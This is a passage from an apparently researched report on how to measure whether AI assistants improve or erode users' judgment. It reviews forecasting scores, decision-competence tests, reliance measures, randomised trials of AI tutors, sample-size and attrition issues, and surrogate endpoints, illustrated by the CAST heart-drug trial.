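In January her score is 2 × (0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8²), or 0.56, which is worse than the 0.50 she would have scored by saying "50%" every time. In July her score is much better with the assistant but unchanged without it.

The proposal should reward the unaided result, which in this case means no reward, because her score without the assistant is back at 0.56. The improvement to 0.32 with the assistant is worth having, but it mostly reflects how well the assistant forecasts, which a company could measure more easily by scoring the assistant's own forecasts. If the company rewarded the aided score, it could end up choosing an assistant that made her worse on her own, as long as the assistant's answers kept improving.

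Suppose instead that she had learned nothing about world affairs but had learned how little she knew, and had assigned 60% confidence to her answers when working alone. With the same 60 answers correct, she would have scored 0.48. That is worse than 0.32, but the change is in her own judgment, so she would still have it on questions she never thought of asking the assistant.

Her score without an assistant matters somewhat less if she will nearly always have one, as the GPS driver shows. But she still needs judgment of her own to decide what to ask, notice a bad answer, and tell whether a rival assistant is better. An unaided test also doesn't measure whether she relies on an assistant at the right times, so a complete assessment needs a second test in which she works with an assistant that makes mistakes. Everyone should get the same assistant in that test, whichever product they normally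 use, so that differences between assistants aren't mistaken for differences between users.

### Changing one's mind

Good judgment also includes revising a belief by the right amount, which Bayes' rule gives when the relevant probabilities are known. Suppose that 10% of start-ups of a certain kind succeed, and that successful ones are four times as likely as failures to land a large early customer. The chance that a start-up with such a customer will succeed is (0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1), or about 31%. It would be a mistake to stay at 10% after learning about the customer, or to jump to 80% and forget how rare success is.

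The one-hour forecasting test includes tasks of this type. They are quick to score, but a person can learn the formula in an afternoon and still ignore unwelcome news about their own start-up, where nobody gives them a number like "four times" to put into it. Forecasting tournaments offer a more natural record of how people revise their beliefs. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe measures of how often people update a forecast, how far they move it, and how often they re-enter the same number. An assistant could easily raise the first measure by reminding users to log in and adjust their forecasts. A better measure is whether the changes brought the forecasts closer to the truth, but researchers would again have to wait for the outcome. Before using any of these measures to follow people over months, they would also have to establish how much the scores drift when nothing has changed.

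### Tests of thinking and deciding

Critical-thinking tests cover more of the definition of good judgment than forecasting does. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) divides them into three kinds. In standardised tests such as the Watson-Glaser, people read a short passage and pick out an assumption or a flaw. These tests are easy to score, but people know from the question that there is a flaw to find, and in ordinary life nobody tells them. In questionnaires, people rate their own thinking, and many overrate it. In performance assessments, people read a set of documents that vary in relevance and trustworthiness, then write a reasoned decision about a realistic civic problem.

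Zhi and colleagues gave 393 people a performance assessment in which they read documents and wrote an essay, with either 10 or 30 minutes to finish. Some had a language model from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all. With 10 minutes, those who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone. With 30 minutes, they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. A company could therefore make the same assistant look good or bad for critical thinking by changing the time limit. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between conditions, so self-ratings alone would not have revealed either effect.

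Performance assessments come closest to the judgment that people need in daily life, but they are awkward to repeat because a second sitting needs a new set of documents of equal difficulty. Markers of these essays tend to agree, but this doesn't show that the same person would get the same mark twice. The mark depends mainly on the number and quality of the arguments, so a user could also raise it by learning to list more arguments, even if these didn't affect the decision.

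Tests of decision-making competence measure how well people follow principles from theories of rational choice. *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020) reproduces an item in which a buyer has paid $100 towards a $200 ring when another shop offers the same ring for $90. The $100 already paid is gone either way, so the buyer should switch and save $10. People who score higher overall report fewer bad outcomes such as bankruptcy, even after researchers allow for intelligence and social background.

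The retest evidence for these batteries spans an unusually long period. In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018) tested 146 people with a youth version at age 19 and an adult version at 30. The table also gives each adult task's internal consistency, which is high when people who do well on some of its items do well on the rest.

| Task | What a good score requires | Internal consistency, adult version | Correlation between ages 19 and 30 |
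|---|---|---|---|
| Applying decision rules | Choosing the product that a stated rule picks out | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Recognising social norms | Guessing how many peers excuse bad behaviour | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Resisting sunk costs | Ignoring money already lost | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Resisting framing | Choosing the same way however the options are worded | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Consistency about risk | Giving probabilities that fit together | 0.65 | 0.07 |
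| Under- and overconfidence | Being as sure as one is accurate | 0.80 | −0.03 |
| Whole battery | | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The overall correlation of 0.50 is impressive over eleven years, but much of it comes from the first task, which is also the one most like an intelligence test. Without that task, the correlation falls to 0.35. Confidence, the part closest to the proposal, shows no stability. The confidence task may still work, because the two versions had different questions and the participants had lived through their twenties in between. Calibration may change with experience, which would be good news for anyone hoping that an assistant could improve it. A retest after two weeks would help to separate real change from noise, which is not possible with an eleven-year gap.

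Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report that teaching can raise these scores. In one study, a high-school history course that analysed the decisions of historical figures improved students' decision-making competence as well as their performance in history. This is encouraging because a score that nobody could raise would be useless as a target. But it would be just as easy to coach people for the test. The business school UBC Sauder offers the adult battery and its scoring key to anyone on a web page titled *Adult - Decision Making Competence*. An assistant could teach every user to ignore sunk costs in questions about rings and half-eaten desserts. To find out whether those users also ignore sunk costs in a failing business, researchers would need new problems, preferably ones that don't look like test questions.

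### Telling good advice from bad

None of these tests covers the last part of the definition, knowing when to rely on something else. Researchers on human-AI decisions measure this as appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes as telling an AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice and acting on the difference. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that appropriate reliance is harder to measure than how often people accept advice, because it requires both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

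The usual experiment has people answer a question, see the AI's advice, and answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative cases into four groups and builds two scores from them:

- When the person started out wrong and the AI was right, the score for relying on the AI is the share of cases in which the person switched.
- When the person started out right and the AI was wrong, the score for relying on oneself is the share of cases in which the person held firm.

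Both scores would ideally be 1. To see why researchers need both, suppose a user answers 40 questions. Alone, she would get 60% right and the AI 80%, with their errors unrelated. If she accepts every AI suggestion, she scores 1 for relying on the AI and 0 for relying on herself, and her accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Researchers who checked only whether the AI improved her accuracy would count this as a success, although she would reach 92% if she could always tell which of them was right.

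But accepting every answer may be her most sensible choice. If, like the pharmacist with the database, she can't tell which answers are wrong, her best option is to follow the more accurate party, and a score of 0 for relying on herself doesn't indicate bad judgment. A fair test therefore has to include clues she could notice, such as a source that doesn't support the claim or a number that can't be right.

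The scores are also unreliable, because on average she is right and the AI is wrong on only about five of those 40 questions. One change of mind therefore moves her score for relying on herself by 20 percentage points. A usable test needs either many more questions or an AI that errs more often, but frequent errors make the test easier to coach people for, because those who work out that it is full of bad advice will distrust all of it. A developer could also raise both scores by making an assistant admit when it is unsure. That would improve the assistant, but the user might be no better at spotting errors that come without a warning.

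A questionnaire would be far cheaper. Lau and colleagues developed a 13-item scale of critical thinking in AI use. People rate how much they verify what AI tells them, try to understand how it works, and reflect on the consequences of using it. The retest correlation was respectable, at 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two, but the proposal involves a much longer period.

In a test of whether the scale predicts behaviour, 191 people judged 12 statements from a chatbot, half of them false. Some statements came with a useful link, and others with a broken link, an irrelevant one or none. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 7 percentage points more correct answers, but the scale explained only 6% of the differences in accuracy between people. Scores had no reliable relationship with the Cognitive Reflection Test, but this is little evidence about the scale because practice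 has made that test a much poorer measure.

In the validation studies, people who tend to present themselves favourably did not score higher on the questionnaire. But their answers had no consequences, as they would if a company used the questionnaire to judge its products. An assistant that ended every reply with "remember to check this" could teach users to describe themselves as people who check. The fact-checking task used to validate the questionnaire is a more promising measure, because people have to find the error to score well.

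### When measures disagree

A trial by researchers at Bocconi University and OpenAI, *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The researchers randomly assigned 13 whole classes, with 1,053 first-year students in total, to get ChatGPT running GPT-4o, a short training in causal reasoning, both, or neither. The training, a game of 12 two-option questions with feedback, taught students to explain why a plan should work and say when it would fail. All the students then wrote about 180 words of advice on how the university shop could reach more alumni.

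Three trained raters scored each piece of advice from 1 to 5 on how well it would make alumni aware of the merchandise and get them to buy it. Students with neither ChatGPT nor the training averaged about 2.1. ChatGPT added 0.86 points, and the training added nothing or slightly lowered the score.

The training did better on other measures, which software computed from the same texts. It raised the score for explaining mechanisms by about half a standard deviation and the score for stating when the plan would fail by about 0.85 standard deviations. Trained students also produced ideas that were more varied and less like everyone else's. ChatGPT alone had little effect on any of these measures, although it made the advice more coherent and increased the number of ideas. A company would therefore conclude that the training had failed if it relied on the raters, and would conclude much the same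 about ChatGPT if it relied on the reasoning scores.

The raters gave lower scores to texts that explained mechanisms, said when a plan would fail, or departed from the usual ideas. This doesn't mean they were wrong, because they were judging marketing advice against a marketing rubric, and in a 180-word text, a paragraph of caveats takes up space that could describe another way to reach customers. The reasoning scores are also open to doubt, because a language model assigned them from the wording alone, and students who had just been taught to state conditions may have learned mainly to write sentences that look like conditions. With only three or four classes in each group, differences between the classes could also have affected the results.

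The raters' agreement with one another gives reason for caution about reliability. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.53 for texts by students who had only ChatGPT and 0.28 for texts by students who had neither ChatGPT nor the training. Marks were thus most consistent for the work that revealed least about what the student could do alone. OpenAI makes a similar point for schools in its own summary, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), writing that a polished final answer is now weaker evidence of what a student understands.

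The experiment took place in a single session of about 45 minutes, and nobody tested the students again without ChatGPT. Asirvatham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the students who used ChatGPT learned anything or only got better answers. The effect of the training may also be temporary, since students wrote their advice minutes after the game, with a reminder in front of them to use the skills the game had taught.

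## Study designs that can show a lasting change, and what they have found

An experiment that ends after 45 minutes, like the one at Bocconi, can't show how an assistant affects its users over months. To measure that, researchers need a comparison that stays fair throughout the study and a final test that people take without the assistant.

### Comparing one assistant with another

Most trials of AI compare people who have it with people who don't. A school deciding whether to allow chatbots needs that comparison, but a developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs a trial that compares the versions, because its users will get one or the other.

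Let J(A) be the average judgment quality of a group of users after six months with assistant A. Let J(B) and J(0) be what the same users would have averaged with assistant B and with no assistant. A trial of A against no assistant estimates J(A) − J(0), but the developer needs J(A) − J(B). The two can have opposite signs, because A could leave users worse off than no assistant would but better off than B would.

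Li, Liu and Ye randomly assigned 583 students in twelve analytics courses to practise with a search engine, standard ChatGPT, or a guided version of the same model, according to the blog review *The Answer Machine*. The guided version differed only in about 200 words of instructions, which told it to break problems down, supply background knowledge and never give the final answer. Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher than the search-engine group during practice, but 4.18 points lower on a paper exam without any tools. Students with the guided version scored 9.23 points higher than the search-engine group on that exam.

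The trial would have suggested that AI harms learning if it had tested only the standard version, and that AI helps if it had tested only the guided version. A developer needs to know the difference between the two versions, which was 13.41 points (9.23 − (−4.18)).

That subtraction is safe because both versions were compared with the same search-engine group on the same exams. If one team tests A against no AI and another tests B against no AI, the students and exams will usually differ. Even if the students and exams were comparable, the developer would need about four times as many people in total to match the precision of a direct comparison, because the result would include chance error from both trials.

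*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026), a paper on how people's thinking changes with long use of AI, argues that long-term studies don't have to compare using AI with not using it, because in real life the AI stays available. These studies still need to test people periodically without AI.

### Access followed by an unaided test

The usual trial gives AI to a randomly chosen group of people, then tests everyone without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. To keep that advantage, researchers compare people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the AI, because people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't.

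In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only one of the two groups could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later they returned for a longer test and a new essay on the same topic, again without help. The researchers hadn't told them to expect more tests.

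Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, though this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). Graders also rated their second essays 0.24 standard deviations higher, with similar uncertainty.

More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for 17 to 22% of the immediate gain. The later result doesn't have this problem, because nobody broke the rules in the second session, but it is less precise.

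The estimated gain after one week also differs between drafts. Contractor and Reyes reported it as 0.27 standard deviations in the March 2026 draft and 0.21 in the October draft. In percentage points, it was 5.1 in the July draft and 3.9 in the October draft. All three drafts describe the same experiment, so the changes come from the analysis. With only about 100 people in each group, reasonable choices about how to analyse the data can noticeably change the result.

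The chat logs suggest that studying access alone is crude, because students with access used the AI in different ways. Contractor and Reyes judged that 61% of the AI users had worked with the AI, for instance by asking it to explain concepts, while 9% had it do the work for them. Most of the rest did both. Raters scored the first essays of those who had it do the work 1.50 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, when these students wrote on their own, their essays scored 0.14 standard deviations below the control group's. But this group was only about half a dozen people, and they had chosen for themselves how to use the AI.

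Two larger trials had opposite results. Google DeepMind's LearnLM team worked with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, some classrooms used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons, while the others continued as usual. According to Contractor and Reyes, students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an unaided test. In Li, Liu and Ye's trial at Chinese universities, students who practised with standard ChatGPT did worse on the exam than those who practised with a search engine.

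Both results may be right. The trials differed in their students, subjects and assistants, and in what the students without AI did instead. Together they show that "access to AI" covers different treatments with different effects. Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 other experiments and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Their average combines plain chatbots with purpose-built tutors, so a developer can't use it to choose between them.

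*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people persisted less and did worse on their own after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI help. The paper raises the possibility that such effects accumulate with daily use, but sessions this short can't show whether they do. People may be discouraged for a few minutes after losing the help and then recover. They may also be learning to expect help, in which case the effect could grow with each session.

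The trial closest to a test of reasoning used logic puzzles. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to put six objects in order using five clues. Participants first worked alone, then spent 20 minutes with either no help, cheap hints or more expensive hints, and then worked alone again. The "AI" was a simulation that revealed the position of one object at a time and was never wrong.

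In the final round, the three groups were about equally accurate. People who had cheap hints earlier took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had no hints. With only about 40 people per group, the accuracy result can rule out only a large difference. The experiment also doesn't show whether skill at these puzzles carries over to weighing evidence about a mortgage or a medical treatment. But it does illustrate the danger of testing people while they have help, since hint users' scores overestimated how well they would do alone.

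Each of these designs needs a group that doesn't use AI. This is easy to arrange for an hour in a laboratory, but it would be close to impossible for six months at Middlebury, where more than 80% of students already used AI when the trial took place. Volunteers willing to avoid it for that long would be unusual.

### Changing how the assistant behaves

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone an assistant and randomly varying how it behaves, which is also the comparison a developer needs.

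Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, published in *PNAS* in 2025. One group practised mathematics with a plain chat interface to GPT-4, another with a tutor version that gave hints designed by teachers, and a third without AI. The plain chatbot group did 48% better than the group without AI in practice but 17% worse on the exam that followed, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education*. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), reports that the tutor's safeguards largely removed the loss. Contractor and Reyes put the gap between the tutor and plain chatbot groups at 0.18 standard deviations.

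The two assistants differed in accuracy as well as in their willingness to give answers. The US public broadcaster KQED reported that the plain chatbot answered only half of the problems correctly and used a wrong method 42% of the time, while the researchers had given the tutor version the correct solutions. Some of the benefit that seems to come from hints may therefore come from the tutor's accuracy. The exam also took place in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the trial provides little evidence about lasting effects.

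Li, Liu and Ye's result is easier to interpret because they changed only the instructions to the model. *The Answer Machine* adds that the guided version's advantage persisted in an assessment weeks later. It also reports that students rated the guided version, which taught them more, higher for usefulness and learning value. This is awkward for the argument's first premise, that approval misses long-term effects. Yet students used the standard version 12.9% more often, so a company that relied on usage instead of ratings would have chosen the version that taught them less.

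Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered learners towards a particular way of using the same AI tool. In four, steering learners towards doing more of the thinking themselves raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. But several of the six changed what the learners did, through written advice or compulsory note-taking, and did not change the assistant. Only two clearly varied the assistant. One was Bastani and colleagues' trial. In the other, Bassner and colleagues (2026) detected no difference in learning between students who used a structured tutor and those who used ChatGPT.

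A trial at a Chilean university shows that advice to users can affect how well they learn with an assistant. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) studied an econometrics course in which every student had access to the same assistant. Before the midterm, a random third of the students received emails encouraging them to use it. Reported use rose by 11 percentage points, but marks did not improve. Before the final exam, a new random half received emails on how to learn with the assistant, including prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and practice questions. Among the 289 students analysed, this advice raised exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations. The gain came from open questions that called for structured reasoning, and there was no detectable gain on multiple-choice questions.

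An assistant could presumably give this advice itself, but a developer would have to test that separately, because students may pay more attention to an email from their course coordinators the week before an exam than to a chatbot that declines to answer.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial of assistants that instructors built for their own classes. Some assistants helped students navigate the course, and others asked Socratic questions and withheld final answers. Because each instructor chose the design, any difference in results between the Socratic classes and the others could partly reflect differences in teacher and subject.

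Experiments outside education give weaker evidence that an assistant's behaviour has lasting effects. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one over three weeks and found that users of each scored almost the same on intellectual humility. Kirk and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with users. They found only limited evidence that users' psychological well-being changed over weeks of contact.

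*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, describes several effects that grew with the number of sessions but were about the same size in every experimental group. Over the sessions, people felt closer to the model and told it more about themselves. A developer who had followed users of only one version would have seen real changes and might have credited them to that version. The comparison suggests that repeated contact with any of the versions would have had much the same effect, which the third premise of the argument rules out.

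Longer comparisons between versions of an AI system are feasible. Poulidis and colleagues (2025) compared two forms of AI help in a 12-week chess programme. Both offered tips at key moments, and one also let students ask for help whenever they liked. Chung and colleagues (2026) used a high-school Python course to compare a tutor that adapted the practice problems to each student with one that used a fixed sequence. Each trial concerned a particular skill, and the Python trial varied which problems students saw, not how the tutor talked to them.

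### Taking the assistant away

Withdrawal studies recruit people who already use AI and pay some of them to stop. These studies can detect effects that have built up over years of ordinary use, which a trial with new users would miss.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 American ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages. Of the 14-day participants who finished, 81% complied fully. Loneliness in the 14-day group fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, and the 14-day group met more people in person. In a follow-up two weeks after the study, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues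 for help they would normally have sought from AI.

Zhao and colleagues did not test reasoning. Two weeks after AI use resumed, the 14-day group reported feeling more competent, by 0.18 standard deviations, but this does not show that they performed better without AI. A similar study could include a reasoning test. However, someone who has relied on AI for three years may still be relearning how to work without it after two weeks, so the result could reflect the disruption of stopping as well as the lasting effect of use.

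The participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who depend on it most would probably have refused, and their judgment should be the proposal's main concern. Developers would find this design more useful if they randomly moved existing users to a different assistant instead of to none.

### Following a changed belief

The most durable effect found from a short conversation with AI is a drop in belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it using evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

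This shows that researchers can follow the effect of a model's replies for months, but not that anyone reasoned better. A person who gives up one false belief because an assistant presented good evidence may be just as likely to believe the next false claim, and may also believe an assistant that presents bad evidence. To find out whether people's reasoning had improved, researchers would have to show the same people new claims, some true and some false, and let them judge without help.

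*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes research that looked for this kind of improvement. AI assistance raised people's accuracy immediately, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from session to session. Their accuracy on new items straight after using the AI fell over the weeks. A trend over time is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups, because the items or people's motivation may change too. Still, these results are a reason not to treat corrected beliefs as a sign of better judgment.

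### Records and surveys

Most of the evidence on effects that take years to appear comes from people who chose when to start using AI. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, combined 30 months of school records for 26,811 Chinese students with a survey asking when they had started. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on homework fell by 30%. Their monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 24% on the high school entrance exam and by 18% on the college entrance exam, but the full loss took about two years to appear.

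If that delay is real, an eight-week trial would miss most of the harm. But the evidence for the delay is weak. Only students who started using generative AI by mid-2023 could have had two years of use when the data ended in June 2025. Few students in the county used it that early, and those who did were probably unusual.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in students' marks after they start using AI with the change among students who never start. It works if both groups' marks would have moved in parallel without AI. Suppose a boy loses interest in school in March, starts having a chatbot do his homework in April and does badly in his exams in May. A researcher using this method would attribute all of the decline to the chatbot, including the part caused by his loss of interest.

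The size of the estimate is another reason to doubt it. A fall of 20% in monthly exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations, or about half that by the measure other studies usually use. Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of only 0.10 standard deviations across 747 randomised trials in education. Strömberg and colleagues also found that the losses came mainly from the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework suspiciously fast. Those who took as long as non-users lost little. That fits the experimental evidence that the way people use AI matters, but the students who took their time may simply have been more careful to begin with.

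Records from a mathematics platform show more clearly how study habits have changed. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found that the time college students spent on problems that AI can readily solve fell by 2.8% per quarter after ChatGPT's release, or 26.9% over eleven quarters. The fall was 31.3% among high-school students, and there was no detectable change among ten-year-olds. This pattern disappeared when college students worked under supervision, so they had probably not just become more efficient. The records provide good evidence about the effects of AI's arrival, but they don't show which assistant would do the least damage.

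Simple before-and-after comparisons are weaker still. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported signs that doctors became less skilled at colonoscopy after they began using AI routinely. But as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* notes, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed over the same period.

Another problem with surveys is that they record what people think of themselves. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave survey, respondents' confidence in solving problems on their own declined over six months. They may have lost skill, or they may have been overconfident and learned to judge themselves more accurately, which would be an improvement. Researchers can't tell which without a test that has right answers.

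Correlations between how much people use AI and how well they reason are also hard to interpret. People who reason poorly may use AI more often, and so may students with harder courses or workers with less time. A survey can help researchers decide what to measure in a trial, but developers can't use it to decide which of two assistants to release.

### How many people a trial needs

Statisticians usually plan a trial so that it would detect a true effect four times in five and give a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. With two groups of equal size and an effect of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is:

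n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the detection rate. Because d is squared, detecting an effect a quarter as large requires sixteen times as many people. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires 400 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.05 requires 6,400.

The required sample size counts only people who finish the study. If only 40% answer the follow-up, researchers must enrol 16,000 people per group to detect an effect of 0.05. Testing everyone at the start reduces the number needed, because researchers can then adjust for differences that existed before anyone used the assistant. If first and last scores have a correlation of r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.65 reduces it to 58% of the original number.

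| True difference between the assistants | People per group who must finish | Enrolled per group if 40% finish | Enrolled per group with a first test (correlation 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 1,000 | about 580 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 4,000 | about 2,300 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 16,000 | about 9,200 |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic for a release decision, because successive versions of a commercial assistant are much more alike than the two assistants Bastani and colleagues compared. Those differed by 0.18 standard deviations, but one gave out answers, often wrong ones, while the other was built to teach. Users of commercial assistants also talk to rival assistants. If they took half of their questions to a rival, a difference of 0.1 might shrink to 0.05, and the trial would need four times as many people.

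School trials need more students because classmates share a teacher and tend to resemble each other. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. For classes of 30 and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 3.9. On those assumptions, the 1,423 students included in LearnLM's Sierra Leone analysis would provide about as much information as 365 students assigned individually. A company can avoid this increase by assigning its users individually.

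### Who answers the follow-up

Drop-out does more than shrink the sample. Suppose that two assistants have exactly the same effect on judgment. Half of each assistant's users are careful reasoners who score 0.8 standard deviations above average, and the other half score 0.8 below. Among users of assistant A, 40% of both kinds answer the follow-up, so the average score is zero. Assistant B challenges people more, which the careful reasoners enjoy and the others don't. As a result, 45% of the careful reasoners answer and only 35% of the others. The average among B's respondents is:

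(0.45 × 0.8 − 0.35 × 0.8) / (0.45 + 0.35) = 0.1

Assistant B now appears to improve judgment by 0.1 standard deviations, twice the effect in the bottom row of the table, although it had no effect. The overall response rate is 40% for both assistants, so comparing response rates would not reveal the problem. Enrolling more people would make the researchers more confident in this wrong estimate.

A first test would correct this error, because it would show that B's respondents already reasoned better at the start. It couldn't correct for people who stop answering because their judgment has declined since that test. Someone who has come to trust the assistant completely may see no point in taking a test without it.

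Incentives can also create the imbalance. Zhao and colleagues paid an $80 bonus for 14 days without AI and $5.71 for one day. In the 14-day group, 85.9% completed the main study's final survey, compared with 74.3% in the one-day group. The statistical model assumes that, among people who had given similar answers earlier, those who left would have answered like those who stayed. An analysis that gave more weight to remaining participants who resembled those who left produced similar results, but neither approach can correct for differences the surveys didn't measure.

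Contractor and Reyes paid students $50 for attending both sessions and only $5 for attending the first alone, and 97% returned. Such high retention is much easier to achieve on a small campus after a week than across a country after six months, but it suggests spending more of a fixed budget on follow-up and less on enrolment. Enrolling 7,100 people per group and following up until 90% respond yields about as many answers as enrolling 16,000 with a 40% response rate, and leaves far less room for bias.

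### The missing trial

None of these trials compared assistants by testing people's general reasoning, without help, after months of use. Wu and colleagues tested puzzle-solving within a session of about an hour. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to comparing two assistants' effects on judgment over time. They measured intellectual humility over three weeks and found no difference between the assistants. The trials that ran for two months or more tested mathematics, chess or programming.

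There is good evidence that an assistant's behaviour affects how well students learn a school or university subject. Two trials found that students got better exam results with an assistant that guided them than with one that gave them answers, although Bassner and colleagues' structured tutor did no better than ChatGPT. We can only guess whether an assistant's behaviour also affects how well people learn judgment. It could, if judgment improves with practice as algebra does. But people who ask for advice about a job or a marriage often never find out whether they were right, whereas students practising algebra find out soon.

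Existing methods are enough to run a trial that would settle the question. A company would randomly assign consenting users to an assistant that answered directly or one that first asked for the user's own view. It would test everyone's reasoning without the assistant, at the start and again after six months. If the true difference were 0.1 standard deviations and 40% of users stayed to the end, starting with about 2,300 people on each assistant would be enough to detect it.

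## Early measures that could stand in for the long-term effect

A six-month trial would come too late for most release decisions, since the developer would probably have replaced both assistants by then. The developer could still learn from the results which behaviour helps users, but to decide on next month's model it needs a surrogate it can measure within days or weeks.

Online platforms have for years had to predict long-term effects from short experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a day-long workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, but the platforms mostly care about results over a quarter or a year. Their standard task is to use a week of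 clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change will affect the number of daily users six months later. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbot companies may face a similar problem when they adjust a language model or its standing instructions.

### What a surrogate has to do

A trial of a cancer treatment may need years to show whether patients live longer, while a scan can show much sooner whether their tumours have shrunk. Patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer, but Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that such a correlation is not enough to justify substituting one measure for the other. By his definition, a measure is a surrogate only if testing whether treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome.

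Prentice turned this into two conditions that researchers can check. The surrogate must help to predict the outcome, and once the surrogate is known, the treatment must add nothing to the prediction. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the late outcome, the second condition is:

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

The condition requires, roughly, that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate is the share of sessions in which users try a problem before asking for help. Two otherwise similar users both try first in 40% of their sessions, but one uses assistant A and the other uses assistant B. Under the condition, they must have the same expected score on a reasoning test six months later. If B's explanations are often wrong, its user will probably do worse, and the condition fails.

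A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular comparisons. In one of Prentice's examples, researchers might use people's smoking histories to compare educational programmes meant to prevent lung cancer, but not drugs with the same aim, since the drugs don't work by changing how much people smoke. Similarly, the share of sessions in which users try first might be adequate for comparing two sets of instructions for the same model, but useless for comparing two models that differ in accuracy.

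*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people planning medical trials, calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". Checking them requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the late outcome for the same people, which researchers hoped to avoid collecting. Even with those data and random assignment to treatment, the link between surrogate and outcome may not be causal, because surrogate values emerge after treatment starts and something else may influence both.

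### The heart drugs that raised deaths

Heart attack survivors who have certain extra, irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress those beats, so it seemed natural to expect them to save lives. *Preliminary report* (1989), the first publication from a large trial of three such drugs, noted that nobody yet knew whether they did.

The trial, known as CAST, randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after doctors had found a drug that suppressed their irregular beats, so the surrogate had already improved in the patients being compared. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The investigators stopped giving both drugs.

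The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), attributes 43 deaths among patients on the drugs and 16 among those on placebo to irregular heart rhythms. The drugs suppressed the warning sign, but more patients taking them died from the condition it warned of, and the investigators could not explain why. Non-fatal problems such as heart failure, fainting and further heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so tracking more early measures might not have revealed the danger either.

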